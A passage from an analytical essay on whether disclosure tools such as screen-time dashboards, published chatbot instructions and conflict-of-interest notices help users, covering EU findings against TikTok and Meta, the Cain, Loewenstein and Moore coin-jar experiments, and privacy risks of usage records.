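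Some people who don't change their habits are probably content with them, though. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that for 22% of their participants, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day. A report hasn't failed such people if it doesn't change their habits.

The informed-choice view also fits some displays better than others. Fung (2013), in *Infotopia*, imagines a society in which citizens have plenty of information about the organisations they rely on to meet their vital interests. A card quoting a chatbot's hidden instructions provides this kind of information, whereas a screen-time report describes the user and contains almost nothing about the company.

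### Who should do the work?

Critics of transparency as a way of governing software argue that it relies too heavily on individuals, who may lack the time or expertise to interpret the information or have no comparable service to switch to. Disclosure also changes little if a company can safely ignore what people think of it. *Transparent to whom?* similarly argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and one person looking at their own usage data is hardly such an audience.

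European regulators have come close to adopting this view. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive and breaks the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes the app's time management tools as "easy to dismiss" and adds that parental controls take time and skill to set up.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) calls on their owner, Meta, to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". In November the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, over harmful "rabbit holes" in its main feed.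 Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomed the finding and called for binding design rules instead of quick fixes.

It is harder to show that visible tools have replaced changes to the product. TikTok introduced its default limit for minors in March 2023, and almost three years later the Commission was still objecting to the app's infinite scroll and autoplay. Critics would expect this, but TikTok might have kept both features even without the limit. The allegation that TikTok judged the limit partly by public trust suggests a motive to offer it instead of changing the product, but doesn't show that TikTok did so. Some tools are themselves changes to the product. Instagram's Your Algorithm, for example, alters what the feed recommends.

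The tools haven't protected the companies from the Commission, which cited the tools' weaknesses as part of its case. The Commission wants better screen-time breaks as well as different feeds, so it doesn't treat tools and redesign as alternatives.

In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Digital Services Act neither defines nor explicitly prohibits addictive design. The firm also argues that recommenders exist to engage users by finding relevant content, and that a forced redesign could hurt creators, advertisers and small businesses. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis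 of the Meta finding contestable.

The best argument for user choice is probably that people differ. Estimates of unwanted use in the Phone Dashboard experiment varied widely, and a compulsory break is a nuisance to someone who is enjoying a film. This is a good argument against bans, but a weaker one against changing defaults. If autoplay is off by default, anyone who likes it can switch it back on, so the effort falls on people who want autoplay instead of on those who don't.

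Some disclosures may also increase pressure on companies. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for organisations that use such methods. A display of the user's own habits might reduce that pressure by suggesting that the problem lies with the user, but this is speculation.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known evidence that disclosure can do harm comes from an experiment with jars of coins. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate how much money was in each jar after seeing it briefly from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimate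 was too high. Only some estimators were told of this conflict, in a note under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, and this difference was not statistically significant. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates varied more, so the typical error grew by 30%.

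Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons the advice got worse. Advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the other person has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice.

A later experiment, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), also found that advisers suggesting house prices gave more biased advice with disclosure, and Sah replicated this in 2019. The harm to the people receiving advice is less certain. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on their estimates, although they earned less with disclosure when she combined her results with the original ones.

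Other experiments had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect or faced penalties. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor with ties to a drug company usually believes in the drug, so patients can't easily tell whether the advice is biased.

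Concern for reputation doesn't always make disclosure work either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that it made advice less self-serving only when there was no disclosure. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The paper cites a study of American states that required public disclosure of payments to doctors, which found that payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

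*Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money, suggesting that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest but generally does little when the conflict is unavoidable. Similarly, a company that has to publish its chatbot's instructions can delete the embarrassing ones, but it can't so easily remove a slant the chatbot picked up in training, and may not know the slant exists.

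Disclosure might relieve the guilt of the people who write a chatbot's instructions, though the chatbot itself presumably feels none, and those people could make it pushier to compensate for sceptical users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment couldn't detect this, because the chatbot had the same instructions whether or not people saw the card. A campaign would have to roughly double its chatbot's persuasiveness to cancel out the card's effect, which may be difficult because the researchers had already chosen an unusually persuasive prompt.

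Cain and Banker suggest that relying on disclosure could replace efforts to reduce the conflicts themselves, a simpler harm that may be the most consequential. Like the similar argument about shifting responsibility, this one lacks direct evidence.

### The privacy cost of keeping a record

The most informative dashboards also need the most data. Phone Dashboard logged which app was on the screen every five seconds. To show whether someone's opinions had drifted over a year of chatbot use, a company would have to store those opinions for a year, creating a sensitive record that might not otherwise exist.

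A dashboard makes data easier for other people to read, even if the company already holds that data. Someone who has asked a chatbot how to leave a violent partner may be in danger if that partner opens the monthly recap. Leaving out sensitive topics reduces the risk but makes the record less useful. Deleting old conversations also makes it less useful, because it removes the baseline for later comparisons. Keeping the record on the user's own device would protect it from a breach at the company, but not from a partner who knows the passcode.

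A privacy dashboard could also reduce privacy indirectly, without any leak, if it reassures people and they share more as a result. In Farke and colleagues' study, 40% of people became less concerned about Google's data collection after looking through their own records, but the study didn't measure whether they then shared more.

### What each side should accept as a test

Experiments can't settle some of these disagreements. People who believe they have a right to know what a company has inferred about them value that knowledge whether or not it changes what they do. Those who think companies should make their products safe won't be satisfied with an effective dashboard, because users would still have to protect themselves. Data also can't determine how much guilt is acceptable in return for a lower gas bill.

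Researchers could partly test whether people who see their record and change nothing are content. They could show everyone their record, give a random half an easy way to act on it, and ask both groups a month later whether they are happy with their use. If many people in that half make changes and keep them, defenders of informed choice should accept that inaction is a poor sign of contentment. If hardly anyone does, critics should accept that most people were content.

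The claim that dashboards stand in for product changes is harder to test, because companies decide when to release both. Researchers could tell a random half of survey participants that an app offers a usage dashboard, then ask everyone whether they support rules on autoplay. Lower support in the informed half would show one way dashboards could delay regulation. A platform could also compare a prominent usage display with autoplay switched off by default, and measure how much time people later say they regret. If regretted time were just as low with the display, critics would have to base their argument on whether users or platforms should make the effort.

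To find out whether disclosure does harm, researchers have to let both chatbot companies and users react to it. Auditors could send the same questions to commercial chatbots before and after a disclosure rule takes effect, in countries with and without the rule, to see whether the answers become more slanted. An experiment could then measure how accurate people's judgments are after they read those answers with and without the disclosure. Supporters should give up a rule that makes judgments less accurate, even if users say they like having the information. If judgments improve and the answers are no more slanted than before, opponents should stop claiming that this kind of disclosure backfires.
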